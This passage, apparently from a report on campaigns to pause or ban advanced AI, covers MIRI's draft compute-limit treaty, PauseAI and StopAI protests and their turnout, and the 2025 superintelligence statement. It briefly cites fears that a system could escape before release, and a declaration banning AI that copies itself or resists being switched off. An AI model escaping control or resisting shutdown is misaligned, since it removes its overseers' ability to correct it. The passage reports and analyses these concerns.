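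The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Free |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold used by PauseAI and StopAI. Some models from 2025 already exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

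The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. MIRI calls this "normally a bad idea" but sees no alternative, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the monitored range.

Verification would begin with the chips, because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones that few companies make. Governments would find the existing stock through sales records, intelligence work, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed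 tamper-resistant monitoring devices. Research is harder to police. MIRI proposes using interviews and informants, and estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to comply, and could move on to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development". This wording would allow the airstrikes described in the TIME essay, though it does not mention them.

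The restrictions would last until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems, which might take decades. MIRI concedes that the plan would sacrifice useful technology, end the American lead and give governments powers they could abuse. It answers the last point by arguing that the present race could leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence. It also concedes that a country with a stock of chips could break the agreement quickly, and that new methods needing less computation would undermine it. *AI Radar #27* called the plan "draconian", but described the disagreement as mainly about facts, because people who do not expect AI to surpass humans see no reason to accept such sacrifices.

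MIRI wrote that the political will for the agreement did not exist and proposed reaching it in stages, starting with transparency measures. The concession is sensible, but it fits poorly with a communications strategy based on distrust of half-measures.

### Has candour won more than caution?

Bluntness has harmed MIRI less than it feared and has clearly not made it an outcast, though there is no way to know how many invitations it has missed as a result. In December 2023, nine months after the laughter at the White House, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was one of 16 people at a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Stewart reports that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking each guest for the probability of doom. In 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard and at a meeting of chief executives. He also sat on a panel hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended the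 evening by backing a treaty to ban superintelligence.

It is harder to show that the campaign persuaded people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found that the Harvard audience rated the risk higher after the talk, but these people had chosen to attend. The fairest comparison for Yudkowsky's essay is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen both read aloud in speeches in the autumn of 2023. When a reporter asked about the essay at the White House, people laughed. The more cautious text therefore got a better response from officials that year. Its wording was not the only reason, since the company heads who signed it surely helped, and MIRI could fairly reply that the speeches did not produce a halt either.

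MIRI reviewed the campaign favourably in a post published with its 2025 fundraiser, but gave no measure of whether anyone had moved towards supporting a halt. It cited millions of views for interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares and said the book's ideas were spreading in public debate, though it conceded that "a great deal" remained to be done. It also said that its contacts with policymakers and national security professionals were "paying dividends", but named no decision that they had changed. A staff member answering comments on the appeal cited the book as evidence that MIRI could succeed at unfamiliar work.

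MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million. It was still MIRI's largest ever, and 195 of its roughly 350 donors were new. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. The money lets MIRI continue, but most of it came from these two donors.

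MIRI has not softened its conclusion, but it no longer relies on its full message alone to attract people. The draft treaty bases its case on a 10% chance of extinction, far below what MIRI's leaders believe, and invites support from people who worry only about unemployment or misuse. In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, hoping that readers who do not yet fear extinction will become "more inclined to engage" with its views on the long-term risks.

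The largest shift in Washington came in September 2026, and MIRI was not the immediate cause. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that alarm spread through Congress that week. By November, Amram (2026) had counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously (*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*). The totals are approximate because an AI model did the first round of grading and Amram checked the House results less thoroughly.

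MIRI traces the new "global conversation" to Coxon, to calls for a slowdown from AI company heads and employees, and to the summer's security incidents. It wrote that the danger had "only recently" become known in the policy world, after more than two decades of its own warnings. The campaign may still have made people more receptive. In *AI #185*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that people had already begun to admit their fears openly, and that Coxon turned a cascade into an avalanche. A slow effect of the book could explain that earlier openness, but so could the Hugging Face break-in of July. Coxon's warning was about as blunt as Yudkowsky's, so the episode doesn't support using more cautious language. It does suggest that Congress responded less to the wording than to who was speaking and what AI systems had just done.

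## Street protest by PauseAI, StopAI and their allies

MIRI left street protest to others. The two groups most committed to it are PauseAI, which keeps to lawful marches and lobbying, and StopAI, whose members block doors and accept arrest. Their crowds were tiny until 2026, when the marches grew but also attracted people with other complaints about AI. Attendance therefore no longer shows how many marchers want development to stop.

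### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023, soon after the pause letter. Two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). One was Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. By October the group had planned protests in seven places across six countries, advertised in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) announced another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the first AI safety summit was opening.

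PauseAI is now a federation of national groups. A global organisation helps new groups start, while PauseAI US runs independently. Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, puts the British group's total costs at about £100,000 a year. The global organisation had paid all of this but could do so only until mid-2026, and Miller had not yet found other funding. The $10 million that MIRI received from one donor would cover PauseAI UK's costs for decades.

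PauseAI proposes a treaty under which any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman AI. Miller thinks this would protect countries that fear missing out on the benefits and would let democracies block a system that an authoritarian state meant to use against its own people. PauseAI leaves the details of enforcement to MIRI and others.

PauseAI UK does much of its work away from street protests. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The letter said the UK AI Security Institute, the state body that tests AI models, had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Miller points out that Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced Google, but Google may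 have had other reasons.

In December 2025 PauseAI UK helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. It has since proposed changes to a cybersecurity bill and called for a law on AI companies' liability. PauseAI supports such regulation partly for its own sake and partly to gain credibility.

A commenter on Miller's post, who wanted the group to keep its funding, asked how many MPs had used its speech notes. The commenter also recalled Miller saying that only one or two MPs had come to a film screening the group held in Parliament. Miller's list of events is good evidence that the group was active and had access to politicians, but much weaker evidence that any politician changed position.

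Miller describes two ways the group might eventually win a pause. In one, 10,000 volunteers lobby so persistently that no politician can work on AI policy without hearing from them. In the other, a serious but survivable AI disaster brings a million people to a march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to negotiate. A commenter put the chance of the second at roughly 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that protests keep growing, a 10% chance of a big enough disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds. These inputs are guesses, but the second route depends heavily on a disaster that the campaigners do not control.

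### StopAI, blockades and hunger strikes

StopAI, a small group that emerged in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, has repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of its members. In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco public defender's office walked onto a theatre stage where Sam Altman was speaking and served him a subpoena to testify at the protesters' trial. StopAI welcomed the prospect of a trial because it wanted a jury to consider the danger of extinction.

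In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of StopAI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, the filmmaker whose documentary PauseAI UK later screened in Parliament, began another outside DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Neither company stopped developing frontier models in response.

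Unlike the 2023 pause letter, Trazzi's demand took account of competition, since a conditional promise requires a company to stop only if its rivals also stop. PauseAI took a similar approach in February 2026, when it marched to demand that company heads publicly support a pause (PauseAI 2026, press release).

### How many people turned out

Organisers, reporters and participants often disagree about turnout. For the London march of 28 February 2026, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak. It also reports that Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, put attendance at 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". That number is almost certainly wrong, because PauseAI's own press release claimed only "more than 300".

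The size of PauseAI's London rally of 21 November is less certain. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, put it at about 1,000, as did Mills. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish national news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reported "hundreds". Anadolu is the strongest of the three sources, so 1,000 is best treated as the upper end. A crowd of 800 or 900 would fit all three reports.

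There is less evidence for the march of 5 December. Mills counted hundreds of people. In a Telugu report, *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, Kumar (2026) confirms the march and its route and calls it large, but gives no attendance figure.

Protests outside London drew far smaller crowds. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), a report for the television station KTVU, covers a protest at a big technology conference nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) describes a rally at Berlin's Brandenburg Gate on the eve of a government technology summit.

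| Date | Protest | Turnout | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first, at DeepMind, London | 2 | Joseph Miller, in Foot |
| November 2023 | PauseAI UK | About 20 | Commenter on Miller |
| May 2024 | PauseAI UK | About 20 | Commenter on Miller |
| June 2025 | PauseAI, at DeepMind, London | A few dozen; about 75 | Transformer; commenter on Miller |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | 300 at peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
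| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, at Dreamforce, San Francisco | About 24 | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | Freeze AI walkout, at OpenAI, San Francisco | About 24 | KQED |
| 1 November 2026 | PauseAI, Berlin | About 90 | PauseAI Deutschland |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | Hundreds; about 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı; CiudadCCS and Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds | Mills |

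In the spring of 2026 Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling roughly every seven months. That holds if growth is measured from the 20 people of November 2023 to the 300 of February 2026. But Miller also says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers to the February march. A commenter therefore counted only about 150 people as PauseAI's, which gives a doubling time of nearly ten months. Neither figure is a sound basis for a forecast, because there have been so few protests and attendance did not grow between the first two.

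At Miller's growth rate, 300 people in February would have become about 700 by 21 November. The rally may have been larger than that, but by then Coxon had resigned and the public had learned of the summer's security incidents. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days in September. Miller credited Coxon's warning, after which "suddenly the message clicks". Campaigners seldom credit someone else for their growth, so his account is good evidence that outside events caused the surge. PauseAI contributed by having an organisation ready for people to join.

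### Wide concern, small crowds

Polls find broad public worry about AI, yet few people protest. In mid-September 2026, after the heads of the big AI companies had warned about superintelligence, PauseAI held a rally in Berlin, one of the first of its kind in Germany. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) asked why fear of AI drives so few people onto the streets, and profiled Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads the German group.

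Schmidt, who is 30, first thought about superintelligence as a computer science student more than a decade ago. He assumed then that such a machine was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and that other people would deal with it if someone did. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared and he studied AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. He then gave up his doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign.

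One man's story cannot explain a whole country's behaviour, but a person who held any one of his old assumptions could accept the danger and still not protest. Those assumptions also resemble some of the reasons Americans gave Rethink Priorities in 2023 for rejecting the extinction statement.

People who volunteer for these campaigns tend to think the danger is close. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer whom Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiled in October, believes AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She has put her astrophysics degree on hold and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. Few people who tell pollsters they worry about AI hold such a strong belief.

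Turnout also depends on organisation. Even if every marcher in November had joined during September's surge, only a few percent of the new supporters turned up. Signing up online takes a minute, whereas marching in London takes a day and requires a train fare. Miller accepts that concern "does not automatically translate into well-coordinated action", and sees the group's task as mobilising people who are already worried, since other organisations spend more on persuading the public. PauseAI UK recruits through conferences and talks because people sign up for those more readily than for a protest, and can later be invited to protests too.

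London's crowds may be so much larger than Berlin's because its organisers can start from an existing network. Miller notes that London has hundreds of AI safety researchers and more PauseAI members than any other city. Londoners seem unlikely to be ten times as worried as Berliners. PauseAI Deutschland had 15 local groups by November, after growing markedly in the preceding months.

The German group has been better at finding prominent supporters than at drawing crowds to protests. It gathered signatures from 153 professors, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, for an appeal for an AI safety treaty, and has been in contact with more than 100 parliamentary offices since January. But the group acknowledges that the Bundestag has no equivalent of the British bill to ban superintelligence.

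### The wider coalition of 2026

The February march in London brought together people who fear extinction and people who object to AI's present harms, two groups that had long distrusted each other. PauseAI's partner, Pull the Plug, began in late 2025 under Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It wants citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate, to make binding decisions about AI. The coalition asked the British government for such assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

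The marchers' own concerns were more varied. Transformer reported that the environment was one of the most prominent, and that some illustrators were angry that AI companies had used their work. One musician preferred licensing legitimate uses of AI to banning it outright. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd that people from all these backgrounds had reached the same conclusion, "slow down", which is a weaker demand than a pause.

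In the United States, the widest coalition formed around Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that launched in August 2026. KQED reported that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to push for federal legislation. Irreplaceable named 18 partners for its National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October, including the nurses' union, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. In its appeal, Irreplaceable quoted researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI on the danger of extinction and accused the companies of destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities.

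Activists rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses, but there is little sign that the walkout was large. Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, the most obvious target in the country. If every city had drawn a crowd of that size, the national total would have been about 1,200. Other cities may have drawn more, but a partnership with a national union does not mean that its members left work. Irreplaceable had invited comparison with the nuclear freeze movement, but its first walkout came nowhere near the million people that movement brought to New York's Central Park in June 1982.

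Marches on 14 November added jobs, schools and data centres to the demands. In London, the groups that had been partners in February organised separate events. PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November, and Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug followed the same route two weeks later. PauseAI wanted a treaty to halt the training of the most advanced models. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* called for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" and did not mention a pause. It invited people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. Some placards went further than the organisers, including one that read "Stop AI before it stops us".

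### Does a wider coalition help the call for a halt?

PauseAI thinks it can campaign on several dangers of AI without diluting its main message. Miller regards job losses and autonomous weapons as serious problems and also as a "stepping stone" to thinking about the risk of extinction, because people find them easier to picture. The group presents all these dangers as points on a single scale that society moves along as AI grows more powerful. Miller admits that campaigners face strong short-term incentives to water down their message, but thinks PauseAI's name helps protect against this because it states the group's main demand.

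PauseAI's name makes its own main demand clear, but not those of a coalition. A government could meet many of the coalition's other demands without stopping frontier development. It could make data centres use less water, pay artists for their work or support people who lose their jobs. A citizens' assembly might also decide, after hearing the evidence, that development should continue. The December march is therefore poor evidence of support for a halt, even though some placards called for one.

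The October walkout is better evidence, because its central demand was a freeze, and unions and climate groups endorsed it. But according to KQED, the freeze was meant to give the public and Congress time to set rules for AI. PauseAI sets a much stricter condition for ending its proposed pause, which might never end. Congress could satisfy many supporters of the October freeze with a strong law, so a broad coalition is likely to help a campaign for a temporary pause more than one for the lasting prohibition that MIRI wants.

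### Threats and the radical flank

The protest groups reject violence, though a person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone might conclude that violence against it is justified. Miller writes of PauseAI's "absolute commitment to non-violence" and regards it as part of holding the moral high ground. StopAI breaks the law but also describes its methods as non-violent. In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with StopAI. StopAI responded by restating its commitment to non-violence.

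Such episodes, and disruptive protest in general, could also affect support for the movement's moderate groups, which is known as the radical flank effect. The most extreme groups can help the moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or hurt them if the public blames the whole movement for what a few people do.

The closest evidence on how disruptive AI protests might affect support for moderate groups comes from climate protest. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 British adults before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil activists blocked the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify with and support Friends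 of the Earth more.

The researchers questioned the same people twice, so a change in who answered cannot explain the rise. But the whole country could see the news, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and a UN climate summit was under way at the same time. The gain was also small, at 2.6 percentage points, and was in support for an organisation rather than for its policies.

The finding probably applies only partly to AI. Friends of the Earth had been famous for decades, whereas many people have never heard of PauseAI and could not say how it differs from StopAI. Blocking an office door also attracts far less attention than closing a motorway. And legislators may see PauseAI itself as the radical flank, which would make groups that ask only for audits and liability laws look moderate. The members of the European Parliament who distanced themselves from the pause letter's alarm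 in 2023 still asked for stricter rules, much as that theory would predict. The study does not measure the effect of threats or violence, since Just Stop Oil's protesters stopped traffic and did not attack anyone.

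## The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, which nobody had yet built. The institute's pause letter, published two and a half years earlier, had failed to stop any laboratory. The new letter drew a much wider range of signatories than either text of 2023.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls in a single sentence for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last at least until building it has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

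### What each clause means

The proposed ban covers development, so a company would break it by training a superintelligence, even if it kept the system in its own laboratory. The ban extends this far because of the fear of losing control, since a system could escape before anyone sold it.

The signatories want the ban to stay at least until both conditions are met, but they do not promise to support lifting it afterwards. To meet the scientific condition, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so finding a safe design would not be enough if companies seemed likely to use a different one.

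The institute did not say who would judge whether scientists agree or how public buy-in would be measured. A UN panel, a national academy or a survey of researchers could assess scientific agreement, but AI companies employ many of the people best placed to judge. A government could measure buy-in through a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and Americans might accept a system that Europeans reject. The institute cited a US poll as proof that buy-in was lacking, which suggests that a later poll could establish it.

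Definitions of superintelligence also vary. The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the Future of Life Institute's press release lowers this to "most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". An AI that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but could not run a business might be superintelligence under the press release's definition but not the preamble's. A ban on development would also be difficult in practice because developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, and the ban has to take effect before then.

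The signatories disagreed about whether they were asking for a ban. In the same press release, Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence, while Stuart Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

### Who signed and who stayed away

The institute wanted to create "common knowledge" of opposition to a rush to superintelligence. People who were worried would know that many others were too, and that those others also knew the worry was widely shared. An unlikely mix of signatories serves that purpose better than a long list of computer scientists.

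Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell signed the statement, as did Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, but so did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and several musicians and actors also signed.

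Their reasons varied. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and sells advertising, and said this was what companies meant by superintelligence. Products like that are already on sale, and the prohibition would not cover them.

Most of the politicians and officials whom the institute named had left office. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists seven former members of Congress. Another signatory, Mary Robinson, is a former president of Ireland. Former officeholders can lend the proposal credibility, but they can't introduce a bill themselves. According to Axios, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence in September 2026, almost a year after the statement.

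The signatories the institute announced did not include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis or Dario Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement, or Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign. So did two company heads from outside the leading American laboratories: Emad Mostaque, who had signed both 2023 texts, and Zhang Peng of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

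The number of signatures rose quickly. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 on the day of the launch, and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000. By that evening the Future of Life Institute announced over 15,000. Within days the Center for AI Safety put the total above 50,000, and by the end of October the total had reached almost 65,000. The latest count, on an institute page from some time after 24 March 2026, is 134,015.

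Nearly half of those people signed in the first ten days, more than twice as many as signed the pause letter in its first six weeks. The institute confirms email addresses and filters out duplicates, so prank signatures are less of a problem than they were in 2023. But at least 5,000 of the names came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, so part of the growth is due to an existing mailing list.

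### Between the two texts of 2023

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | None given | At least until there is consensus and buy-in |
| Best-known signatories | Scientists and technology figures | Scientists and AI executives | Scientists, clergy, royalty, entertainers, and political figures of left and right |
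| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Not among the announced signatories |

The 2025 statement calls for more than the extinction statement did but, unlike the pause letter, did not require any company to stop work immediately. That probably made it easier for employees of AI companies to sign. Their employers had a stronger reason to refuse, since several were openly trying to build superintelligence, and Altman had said the month before that it might arrive within five years. A similar split appeared in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) names a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters.

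Some supporters thought the 2025 statement repaired damage done by the pause letter. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary by a signatory, argues that the pause letter weakened the extinction statement and for years let opponents mock anyone who raised the danger as someone who had wanted to halt AI at GPT-4. Nate Soares of MIRI would have worded the 2025 statement differently but signed anyway to avoid quarrelling over small differences.

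One reader who signed the statement thought the ban should also cover human-level AI, because a developer could make such a system superhuman by adding hardware. Another reader replied that too few people would have agreed to a ban that broad. If the first reader is right, developers might pass the statement's limit without noticing.

### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He debated it with Tegmark in late 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Superintelligence*. Ball argued that a ban would require a law defining superintelligence, and that any definition would probably cover systems people should want. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up science and surpassed every lawyer and programmer. He expected one by about 2030 and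 did not think it would pose the dangers Tegmark feared. In practice, he said, the government would allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7.

Tegmark had already answered part of this online, arguing that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. In the debate Tegmark went further, saying that the law need not define superintelligence. Regulators would list unacceptable harms, and companies, like drug makers, would have to satisfy independent experts that their systems would not cause those harms.

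Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. American regulators had refused to approve the drug, which spared the country most of the harm, so the actual history supports licensing better than his version does.

Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and Tegmark agreed. Licensing makes the proposal more workable but drops much of what the statement calls for, because an agency could approve a superintelligence on the advice of its own experts, without a broad scientific consensus or any evidence of public support.

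The institute has since put licensing first. In *Statement*, its response to speeches at the UN in September 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who now heads the institute, asked every country to require licences, impose legal liability and exclude unsafe companies from its market (Aguirre, 2026). He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Recursive self-improvement is an activity rather than a level of intelligence, so inspectors could look for it.

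Ball also asked how anyone could show that superintelligence was safe without building at least large parts of it. He thought that allowing only an approved group to do that research would create a monopoly, perhaps a cartel of governments, which could itself be dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander questioned whether a ban had to work that way and whether that would be worse than doing nothing. He also defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people can work out plans once they know others share their concern. Ball's worry still has some force, given the chip monitoring and research bans in MIRI's draft treaty.

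Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The promise to wait for proof of safety troubled him because he could not see how research would continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed that this clause was a concession to people like Ball.

The statement also leaves open whether one country should ban superintelligence before others do. Ball doubted that governments would cooperate, and American politicians have since made competition with China their main argument against any halt. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that with a moratorium "China will overlap us", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, argued that neither the United States nor China wins by building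 something it cannot control. He noted that Xi Jinping had personally sought an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

Zhang's signature shows that at least one head of a Chinese laboratory accepts the principle, but it does not commit his government. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who also signed, conceded that a ban by one country alone would carry real competitive risks. Harris's argument is about a shared ban, so those risks remain.

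In response to concerns about lost benefits, the organisers said that people could have medical, scientific and energy tools without superintelligence. Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far". The commentary added that critics who think superintelligence is distant should expect a ban to have little effect for years. That is a good answer to Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who called the statement a "Stop AI" letter but doubted that even human-level AI was near. It is less convincing as an answer to Ball, who expected the useful systems he described within about five years. It is still an open question whether narrow tools could deliver most of the same benefits, and the statement's supporters have given little evidence that they could.

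### The Pro-Human Declaration and Assembly

In January 2026 the institute brought a coalition together in New Orleans to ratify a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which it published on 4 March. Many of the declaration's 33 principles concern children, privacy, monopolies, deceptive chatbots and company liability. One repeats the call for a prohibition almost word for word, but two changes weaken it. Scientists need only agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely, and the ban lasts "until" the conditions hold, which implies that it then ends.

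Another principle is stricter than anything in the 2025 statement. It prohibits systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves without human direction or resist being switched off, and it sets no condition for lifting the prohibition.

The wider agenda brought in organisations that had not previously campaigned about extinction. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The Declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists them with PauseAI and ControlAI among roughly 40 organisations. But signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. A teachers' union may have signed out of concern about what chatbots do to children, so its signature is weak evidence that it wants superintelligence banned.

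The institute promoted this agenda with up to $8 million of advertising in five states. Ekō also collected public signatures for the Declaration, and its appeal, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), focuses on billionaires, surveillance, disinformation and energy bills. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismissed the institute's work as doomerism that would slow innovation and help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

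On 15 September 2026 the institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which drew several hundred people, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The programme included clergy, film stars and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) had announced that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had alarmed Congress the week before, would also take part.

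Sanders told the audience, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." He urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon, who spoke after him, wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. He thought Congress was too slow and preferred executive action. In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi (2026) concluded that the speakers largely agreed on the need for safeguards but not on which ones. The disagreement is serious because Sanders's treaty depends on cooperation from China, which Bannon wants to isolate.

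The Assembly cannot have prompted Sanders's bill, which he had already announced on 3 September. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. The event could have influenced her, but so could Coxon's warning or the calls for a slowdown from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had dominated the preceding days.

### Borrowed wording in Congress

The 2025 statement's influence on legislation is clearest in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026 to stop the construction of large AI data centres. The bill's findings quote the call for a prohibition on superintelligence in full, including its conditions, and a long passage from the 2023 pause letter. Sanders attributes the 2025 text to Hinton, Bengio "and other technology leaders". He does not mention Bannon, Rice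 or Prince Harry, so the coalition's scientists seem to have mattered more to him here than its breadth.

The quotation shows that Sanders or his staff knew of the statement, but the bill would not enact the ban it called for. Construction could resume once Congress passed laws on the approval of AI products, jobs, electricity bills, the environment and local consent, and these conditions do not mention superintelligence.

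Sen. Bernie Sanders's September bill contains a ban but uses little of the statement's language. The summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence more broadly than the statement does and includes neither of the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition. In his office's announcement, Sanders says that the world's people "must determine that future" and condemns systems that humanity "cannot fully control". Those phrases resemble the statement's references to public buy-in and controllability, but they are too common to trace to one source.

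Sanders quoted a proposal for such a ban in the March bill, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face. He therefore did not come across the idea because of the summer's security incidents, although they may have led him to propose a ban of his own.

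## What opinion polls show from 2023 to 2026

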